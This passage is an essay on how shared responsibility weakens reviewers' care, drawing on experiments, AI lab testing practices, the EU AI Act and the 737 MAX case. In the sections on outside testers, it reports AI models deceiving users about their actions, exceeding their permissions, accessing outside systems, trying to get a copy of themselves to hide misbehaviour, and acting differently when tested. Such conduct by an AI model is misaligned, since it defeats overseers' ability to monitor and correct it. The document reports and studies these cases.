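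The reasoning behind this is easy to set out. Suppose someone thinks the death of eight mice is as bad as losing €50. If the decision were theirs alone, they would turn down the €10. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Let p be the probability of that, which is the probability that this person is pivotal. Refusing costs €10 for certain and prevents a €50 loss with probability p, so it is worthwhile only if

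p × 50 > 10, or p > 20%

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all the others will refuse will therefore take the money, without caring any less about mice. The results fit this account, since participants who thought it more likely that their own choice would decide the outcome were less likely to take the money. But about 18% of those who were certain that their refusal would change nothing refused anyway, so some people do not reason this way.

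Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when participants could either keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% did. The researchers then told every group that its donation had been cancelled and unexpectedly asked its members to choose again. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 points in the groups, but barely changed in a second round among people who decided alone.

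Participants greatly overestimated their own importance. At the actual rate of choosing to donate, the chance that seven others would all do so was about 0.2%. Their mistake made them behave better, and experience partly corrected it. This suggests that accurate information doesn't always improve judgment.

A single annotator's label also rarely decides the outcome. Suppose five people label a post, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. One person's label changes the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens about 15% of the time. An annotator who realizes this might decide that rereading a difficult post is seldom worth the effort. If all five decided that, the majority would be wrong more often. The comparison with the mice is loose, because nobody pays annotators a bonus to do harm and they save only a little effort each time, though they can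 do so hundreds of times a day.

In another version of the charity game, the eight people chose one after another and knew what the earlier ones had done. Of those who chose after someone had cancelled the donation, 95% kept their €10, compared with 32% of those who chose while it was still intact and knew they could still make a difference.

### "Someone else will stop it"

When reviewers take less care, their excuse is usually that a colleague will catch any fault they miss, rather than that the fault will reach the public whatever they do.

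Dana and colleagues tested a similar situation, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). Two deciders each chose either $6 for each of them and $1 for a third player, or $5 for everyone. The unfair split happened only if both chose it, so either decider could guarantee a fair result without the other, which nobody in Falk and colleagues' groups could do. Each was still much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone.

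So people can behave worse in a group even when each of them has power over the outcome. It can be enough that nobody can single them out for blame, or that someone else may do the right thing for them. If a company requires two executives to approve a launch, either can veto it. This evidence suggests that each could still sign in the hope that the other had read the report, rather than being careful as the company might expect.

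Dividing a task can have a similar effect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, participants thought they were helping with memory research. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but participants could hear him protest and scream. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

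In a variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant only read out the memory test while someone else pressed the shock switch, and 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that they excused themselves by saying the responsibility belonged to the person at the switch. Milgram thought this arrangement might be dangerously common, because it is easy to ignore one's responsibility when one is "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions."

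Unlike Ismail, these participants knew what they were contributing to. Milgram also describes a man he calls Fred Prozi, who pressed the switch himself. Prozi stopped at 375 volts, afraid that something had happened to the learner, and asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

Participants in this variation also watched another person agree to give the shocks, and that example, not just the division of the task, may have influenced them. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because in a different version two actors urged the participant to continue and only 29 of 40 did, compared with 37 here. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that obedience was higher when the participant's role was indirect, even after allowing for other differences.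 But only one version, with 40 people, had such a role. They also warn that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

More recent research supports the same conclusion. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes experiments in which people ordered to give someone real shocks felt less responsible than people who were free to choose. Contact with the person affected may reduce obedience a little. In an experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 90% of participants who only tested the learner pressed every switch. The researchers expected participants who had first taught the learner to obey less, and the results partly confirmed this.

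An annotator who marks border crossings is also an intermediate link, but annotators seldom hear anyone in pain, and no experimenter stands over them. Milgram's results suggest that a small role can make people feel less responsible, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully people will label an image.

### Inspecting what a robot has already checked

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than when working alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) looked for it in people who thought a robot had already checked the work. Their experiment is closer to reviewing an AI system than the other experiments are, because it measured how many faults people found.

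The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. The software blurred each picture, and participants uncovered it a little at a time by moving a small square with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board people examined and for how long. Half the participants worked alone. The others saw red marks around the defects that an industrial robot had supposedly found, and had to correct its mistakes.

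The researchers staged the robot's inspections, placing marks so that it appeared to find every defect in the first three-quarters of the experiment and then miss five. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people with a robot partner kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They mention a similar study in which most pilots scanned the display that showed the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the flight. A company that tracks how long reviewers spend on each item could easily miss such a decline in attention, and so could the reviewers themselves.

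This is one small experiment with a borderline result. A difference this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or about 7% counting differences in either direction. An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, which the 2023 paper summarises, found loafing when people worked with another person. Participants checked the quality of chemical products after someone else had checked them. As they learned that the first person made hardly any mistakes, they checked less often, and they missed more faults than people who worked alone.

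Even so, the robot and the human together did far better than the human alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants left its correct marks in place, the average pair found about 94, while people working alone found about 77. Because of inattention, the pair missed roughly one more defect, which matters if that defect is in an aircraft, but the human check still added about three defects to the robot's total.

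### When two reviewers are worse than one

Adding a second reviewer can let more faults through if both reviewers take less care as a result. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 90% of faults and misses 10%. If two such reviewers work independently, a fault gets through only when both miss it, and the chance of that is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if each catches only 60% because they rely on the other, the chance rises to 40% × 40%, or 16%. The pair then misses more faults than one careful reviewer would, and the company pays twice as much.

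| Each reviewer catches | The pair misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 80% | 4 in 100 |
| 70% | 9 in 100 |
| 60% | 16 in 100 |

If two reviewers each catch a share r of the faults, together they miss (1 − r)². They do better than the single reviewer, who misses 10%, if (1 − r)² is less than 0.10, which means r must be above 1 − √0.10, or about 68%. Each reviewer can therefore lose about a quarter of their effectiveness before the pair misses more faults than the single reviewer.

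The calculation assumes that the faults one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Real reviewers often have similar training and overlook similar things. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise 5 of the 100 faults, though each still catches 90 overall. The pair then misses a little over 5 faults instead of 1, and no amount of effort can bring that below 5. Each must also catch more than about 73% of the faults, rather than 68%, for the pair to beat the single reviewer.

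The effect also depends on which reviewer relaxes. If the first still catches 90% of faults and the second catches only 20% of the rest, the pair misses 8 faults in 100, compared with 10 for the first reviewer alone. A careless second check adds little for the effort, but the pair does worse than the first reviewer alone only if the first starts to rely on the second. If the first reviewer's catch rate drops to 60%, the second must catch at least 75% of the remaining faults to restore the original result.

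The experiments with circuit boards and chemicals measured people who checked second. They show that a second check can add less than a company expects, but not how much less care the first person takes on hearing that there will be one. That effect may matter more for AI. A red-teamer who knows that the developer will monitor the model after release is a first reviewer, and so is an annotator when four other people will label the same item.

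### What to tell people about the other checks

Telling reviewers that someone else will check the same work can make them less careful or more careful. According to the research that Cymek and colleagues review, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is very good at it, and when their own work only duplicates the partner's. But people sometimes work harder when others can recognise each person's contribution, because they want to outperform their teammates. Telling reviewers only that someone else will also look therefore encourages them to relax, while adding that their findings will be compared might have the opposite effect.

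Learning that others object can lead people to object too. When two actors in Milgram's experiment refused to go on, 36 of 40 participants also refused. A reviewer who hears that a colleague has doubts about a launch may find it easier to voice their own. But they may also copy the objection without examining the model, so a company that wants two independent opinions should collect both before sharing either.

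Telling reviewers that they are not the only check can do harm even when it is true. Suppose a manager correctly tells each of two reviewers that the other catches 90% of faults. Each reasonably concludes that a mistake will probably not matter, takes less care, and starts catching only 60%. The 90% figure was accurate until the reviewers heard it and changed how they worked. In the study by Falk and colleagues, participants likewise became more selfish as their beliefs about their own influence became more accurate.

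Managers can tell reviewers truthfully that someone else will also check the work, and describe what that check leaves out. "The security team will test this model next" is reassuring but vague. "The security team will test only whether it helps people break into computers, and nobody else will test how it talks to children" is just as honest, and the reviewer learns from it which faults will reach the public if they miss them, and so which part of the work depends on their judgment.

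When the work is divided this completely, nobody will catch what the reviewer misses about children. A company could keep a second check on the most dangerous faults and tell each reviewer how many the other has missed. The participants in Cymek and colleagues' study had watched the robot get everything right for over an hour before it failed. If they had seen it miss a few defects early on, they might have looked harder for the last five.

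## Whether knowledge helps red-teamers and reviewers who lack time or authority

Red-teamers and approval reviewers usually know who built the system and that their findings could affect whether people get to use it, but they may lack the time or authority to act on that knowledge. Even a reviewer who knows which faults nobody else will look for needs enough time to look for them and someone who will act on the findings.

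The evidence on red-teamers comes mainly from what AI companies and outside testers have published about their arrangements. The evidence on approval reviewers also includes experiments and long experience in auditing and aviation.

### What outside testers learn about a release

A red-teamer has practical reasons to ask whether customers will get the same version of the model, which safety threshold a finding could affect, who will decide what to do about the finding, and, later, what they decided.

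OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) partly answers this question. Outside organisations have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. They tested GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability, among other things. OpenAI shared some of its own test results with them. It gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards, and let several read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, and says payment never depends on what they find.

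The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had only days for work that once took months, and that companies often test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. This is slightly too strong, because the red-teamers came from outside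 OpenAI, although OpenAI had organised their work. The institute's testers knew that they had not verified the final version, but knowing this did not give them the access they needed to do so.

OpenAI has published its thresholds, so testers can look them up. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, meaning the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

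A tester who knows this definition of the threshold would record any hints they gave the model, because the level depends partly on whether the model needed guidance. For example, if the model broke into a test network after the tester suggested which server to try, they would note the suggestion along with the success. A tester asked only whether the model can break in would just record a success.

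Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. The rules may also change while testers are working. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI said that its rules were outdated and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

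Outside assessors sometimes learn what came of their advice. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. In response, OpenAI changed some of its procedures, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. However, the assessors' advice concerned how to measure the risk rather than whether to release the model.

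### What testers may say afterwards

A tester who learns that a company has ignored a serious finding may not be free to say so. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish to check that it is accurate and reveals nothing confidential. The contract excerpts OpenAI published treat the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract as confidential.

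METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, disclosed in a note at the top of its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. This was not true of any other report on METR's website at the time. The note lets readers judge METR's independence, but they cannot know whether the approval process changed anything.

Confidentiality can also help testers learn more. In its June 2026 account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it was valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR worried that further training might only teach models to evade OpenAI's monitoring better. Another month with the model would not have resolved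 this worry because, according to METR, no traditional test before release could rule it out, and testers would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### An outside review of the evidence

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that later lead to a catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out which parts of the report's argument METR accepted.

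Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of a critical review by Anthropic staff, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then rated the main claims separately on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning. For instance, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

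Private information changed some of METR's ratings. Anthropic disclosed that an automated search for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. This alone would have increased METR's doubts, but Anthropic added that people had done a basic check of those tasks, and METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task. The flaws meant that the model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model. They also made METR suspect slightly more that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

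METR also found that publishing any of the five removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public much, though Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Someone who read only the public version could therefore learn whether the missing parts mattered.

| | OpenAI's outside testers | METR's review of Anthropic's report |
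|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Early versions of unreleased models | An argument about a model already in public use |
| What the company shares | Some test results, and sometimes the model's reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards | The full report, a draft internal review and answers to questions |
| How they handle secrets | OpenAI approves their publications | METR judges whether the removals were reasonable |
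| What they see afterwards | For gpt-oss, which recommendations OpenAI adopted and why it rejected others | A revised report, which METR also reviewed |

OpenAI's testers work early enough to influence a release, but may see little of the company's reasoning. METR saw much more of Anthropic's reasoning, but by then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR counted the lack of major incidents during those weeks as evidence and said it would have been less confident without it, but nobody could have had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model.

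In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A single yes or no from METR would have hidden all this. Companies could use METR's separate scales with their own reviewers, asking both whether they agree with the conclusion and whether the evidence presented shows it.

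A company can also be open about where it disagrees with its reviewers. When Anthropic published an earlier report of this kind in 2025, it said that the team behind the report largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one but did not endorse every concern in them. It published the report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements. But outside review remains partly optional. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out that the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

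### Tests that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor. But it fell short on staying within the tasks and permissions users had given it, and on telling them what work it had done. The Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

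This shows that testers' findings can stop a launch even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. OpenAI had built the model to do more complex tasks without help, planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and was about to hold its annual developer conference.

It is less clear how much the testers' knowledge contributed. Jain's comments link the decision to specific standards, so someone at OpenAI could connect the findings to a rule about release. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the testers knew those standards beforehand or knew who would decide. The case also does not show what would have happened if only outsiders had found the problem, because these tests were internal and leaders listened to the people responsible for safety.

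Jain also said that the company wants its models to be safe whether staff or customers use them, but sets an extremely high bar for releasing one to customers. A tester should therefore ask which decision a finding will inform. If a model exaggerates how much of a task it has finished, the company might withhold it from customers but let researchers who know about the problem keep using it.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

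Many governments rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes while it is in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something has gone wrong
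- stay aware of automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The first three of these mostly require knowledge, and the last two require power. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The law therefore reflects both the view that judges should be informed first and the view that they should be given authority first. It does not specify how much time an overseer should have for each decision.

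These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, Article 14 describes what an overseer will need but does not entitle anyone to it.

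Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that rules like these work. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and others require that officials' involvement be "meaningful". Green cites research suggesting that people cannot do what the policies require, because they often defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors blame the official.

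Knowledge helps a hurried reviewer most when it points to one quick check. Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags possible fraud, and gives each official two minutes to review a flag, though reading the claimant's file takes ten. Even with thorough training in the software's weaknesses, most officials would have to approve flags without reading the files. But an official who knew that the software often confused people with similar names could at least spend the two minutes checking the name.

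Before an agency adopted a system, Green would require it to show why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan. The welfare office, for example, would have to test whether officials with two minutes catch wrong flags. The requirement would be expensive for small agencies, and trial results might not last once officials got used to the software. But it would put the burden of proof on the people who can change the time limit.

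### People who take the blame for a machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators had formal control of the reactor but did not know the valve was open. They misunderstood what was happening and made matters worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

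Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but automation had also given them few chances to keep up the skills they needed.

Elish chose these cases to explain a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. They do suggest a danger in telling reviewers about consequences without giving them any means to act. At some companies, "You are personally responsible for every command you approve" accurately describes how a programmer's approvals will be used. But it doesn't help a programmer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day identify the dangerous ones, and it gives the company someone to blame.

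### Checking an AI system's suggestions

Task design can also influence reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. A typical screen showed a company's 2020 emissions as 533 tonnes "according to the AI", and participants had to judge whether this was correct. The researchers had written the supposed AI figures themselves to control the mistakes.

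Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work accepted more of the AI's mistakes but rejected fewer correct figures, and overall they were right slightly more often, 68% of the time compared with 66%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

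The extra work therefore changed which errors people made more than how many they made. This still matters when one kind of error is worse. If a programmer can approve a command with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, the company should expect more approvals, including of dangerous commands. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. A company could also require a short reason for approving as well as for rejecting.

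More information did not reliably help. The rules for deciding which figures counted were at the bottom of every screen, yet people caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding those rules, compared with 82% of simple copying errors, such as a wrong digit. The AI got the first three figures wrong for half the participants and right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Participants had to notice the early mistakes themselves, so a clear warning such as "this system gets one figure in three wrong" might have worked better.

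The results on time and money were also mixed. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether or not they answered correctly, though those who took longer over the whole task tended to be more accurate after the researchers controlled for other differences. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Attitudes predicted performance better, with people who were more sceptical of AI overlooking fewer mistakes. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so the finding doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

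The researchers told participants that the suggestions came from an AI, but did not test the effect of knowing how the figures would be used. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can compare ways of organising a review but cannot show whether the review was better than having people read the tables unaided.

When a question has no single right answer, reviewers may move towards an AI's answers without making any obvious mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Some worked alone, and others saw labels that an AI model suggested. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, though most felt more confident. They adopted many of the suggested labels, which changed the overall results. Telling some of them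 that the suggestions came from an AI did not notably change how helpful they found the suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues also showed that a model scores higher when a developer grades it against labels that people produced with its help, because those labels already include some of its own answers. A person who knows that the labels are for research on housing might sensibly accept a plausible suggestion to save effort, but one who knows that they will be used to grade the model should ignore its suggestions, and ideally should not see them at all. In this case, the developer can fix the problem by hiding the suggestions, without telling the reviewer anything.

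### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a reviewer's decisions can affect more than the case on the screen. Since October 2026, the state has let an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. As Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, oversight becomes lighter in stages:

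| Patients | What physicians do | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | They can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient |
| 101 to 500 | Review each decision afterwards | They can contact the patient and correct it |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | They can correct only the mistakes in the sample |

A physician who approves the 40th prescription protects one patient and also adds to the record used to decide whether the pilot moves towards lighter oversight. These two purposes can require different behaviour. Suppose the AI chooses a cream that is stronger than necessary. A busy physician could correct the strength and approve the prescription. The patient would get the right cream, but unless the physician recorded the change as an error, anyone reading the record would count the case as a success for the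 AI.

If physicians caught every mistake, a clean record over 100 patients would be reasonable evidence that the AI makes mistakes with fewer than 3% of patients, but not that it does so with fewer than 1%. If the AI made mistakes with a proportion e of patients, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be (1 − e)^100, which falls to 5% when e is about 3%. If physicians noticed only half the mistakes, the same record would rule out only error rates above about 6%.

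The weekly sample offers much less protection to individuals. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients in a week, a physician checks 10 of them, and one of the 200 has received a harmful prescription. The physician has only a 5% chance of checking that patient. The sample is useful for noticing that the AI has started to make many mistakes. A physician who understood this would report a pattern of small errors instead of correcting them one by one.

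The patient numbers are public, so the physicians could know when each stage ends. There appears to be no public information on whether they are told that their approvals help advance the pilot, or on whether the AI must also stay below a certain error rate. They have good reason to know both. The knowledge could bias them, since a physician who distrusts AI might reject acceptable prescriptions to slow the pilot down, and one who works closely with the company might approve unacceptable ones to speed it up. But the state could check for this by having a second physician review some of the same cases without knowing what the first decided.

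### Making reviewers sign their names

Personal accountability can also make reviewers more careful. Auditing is a useful test of this because the partner who leads an audit has considerable time, staff and authority, including the power to refuse to approve a company's accounts.

For financial years starting from April 2008, British law required these partners to sign audit reports in their own names, not just their firm's. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found that audits seemed to improve. Companies' profits depended less on unusual accounting estimates, which managers can use to make results look better. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors formally expressed reservations about the accounts more often. Audits also became more expensive.

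American regulators introduced a weaker rule in 2017. Firms had to name the partner on a public form, but the partner did not have to sign the audit report. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li and colleagues compared audits affected by the rule with several groups of audits that were not affected at the time. They found no consistent evidence that the rule changed audit quality or price.

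Signing a report may make a partner more careful than being named in a database does, which would explain the different results. But the British rule also took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, so the two influences are hard to separate completely. In both countries, a partner's own firm and clients already knew who had led the audit. The rules mainly gave this information to investors, so they may have added little accountability for partners who cared most about their colleagues' opinion.

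Neither study measured individual attention, and both concern experts who could demand more evidence. A signature can't help a reviewer as much if they have only ten seconds and a single button. It might help stop two executives from each relying on the other to read a safety report, particularly if each had to sign for a different part.

### What the 737 MAX's certifiers did not know

Time and authority do little to help reviewers who lack a vital fact. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

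Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It switched on when both the plane's angle and the force on it were unusually high, and it could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, late in the plane's development, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, removed the force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Someone who had approved the original version could no longer assume that their approval still made sense.

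The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the plane. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change. But key FAA engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not. The training staff also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, when they still understood it to be a system that pilots would almost never encounter.

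The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, similarly found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups, which made it difficult for anyone to see what the whole system could do. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for training. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

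A lack of authority also played a part. The FAA let some Boeing employees check their own employer's work on its behalf. These employees had the facts that the training staff needed. But according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by a committee of the US House of Representatives, some of them raised concerns inside Boeing and did not pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

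Boeing told the training staff about MCAS when it first designed the system, but they also needed to know when it changed, and that the change affected something they had already approved. An executive who approves an AI model based on last month's tests could be in the same position if engineers have since altered its safeguards. The developer could attach a list of all changes made since the tests to the request for approval, and send the same list to everyone who tested the earlier version.

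## Whether someone who does not know the use is responsible for it

The FAA staff who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know how powerful the system had become, and Ismail did not know who would use his transcriptions. Experiments can show whether this kind of ignorance makes people's work worse, but whether it excuses them when something goes wrong is a question for moral philosophy.

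According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an action. The person must have acted freely enough (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what might come of it (the knowledge condition). Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. He pressed the button freely, but if he thought it was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame, unless he should have known better.

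Someone can meet the knowledge condition without having knowledge in the strict sense. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic. The chemist who sold it to him is notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman had no good reason to trust him and did not strictly know what he was putting in the tea, but he is just as guilty. Similarly, an annotator who believes a true rumour that the labels will help a secret police force, and keeps labelling, is not excused by the lack of confirmation.

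Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some would blame John for Mary's broken arm only if he realised she might break it, while others would blame him even if he realised only that someone might get hurt. The stricter requirement would excuse almost every annotator, because they can rarely foresee who will be hurt or how.

### Three annotators who did not know

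Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each outline faces in thousands of photographs. The client uses the outlines to train a system that helps police find and jail peaceful protesters. None of the three knew about this use, but assume that anyone who did know would have been wrong to do the work.

- Ana could not have found out. Her photographs showed ordinary streets. She asked the platform who the client was and got no answer.
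- Ben did not ask. He noticed that most of his photographs showed crowds with placards, and the platform had a help desk that would have told him the purpose.
- Carla noticed the placards and did ask. The company lied to her, saying that a newspaper would use the outlines to blur faces in its pictures of demonstrations.

Rosen and another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, would excuse Ana and Carla, and perhaps Ben too. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that people who act from ignorance are to blame for what they do only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Applied to Ben, the argument goes like this:

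1. Ben did not know that he was helping to jail protesters, so he is to blame for helping only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. People cannot simply decide what to believe. If Ben is to blame for not knowing, it must be because of something he did or failed to do earlier, such as failing to write to the help desk.
3. He is to blame for that failure only if he knew at the time that he ought to write.
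4. If he did not know that either, we have to ask whether he was to blame for not knowing it, and so on back into his past.

Ben is to blame only if, at some point in the chain, he knew he was doing wrong and did it anyway. He is to blame if he thought "I really ought to find out what this is for" and then decided not to because he might lose the job over the answer, but probably not if the question never crossed his mind. People seldom know so clearly that they are doing wrong, so the argument excuses a great deal of ordinary bad behaviour. Rosen concludes that we can never be confident that a particular person is to blame.

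He also thinks people can be blameless for not knowing something they could have found out. His notes for a planned paper, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), describe a walker called Ed who watches for signs but misses them and strays onto private land. Ed could have checked the property records first, but walkers have no duty to do that. Even if someone had secretly put a map of the property lines in his backpack, he would have had no reason to look for it. By contrast, an expert whom others trust with a high-stakes decision can be at fault for not knowing something that was very hard to find out. Ana is much like Ed, while an executive who approves the launch of an AI model is closer to the expert. Ben falls between them, because the placards gave him a reason to look.

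### What people should have known

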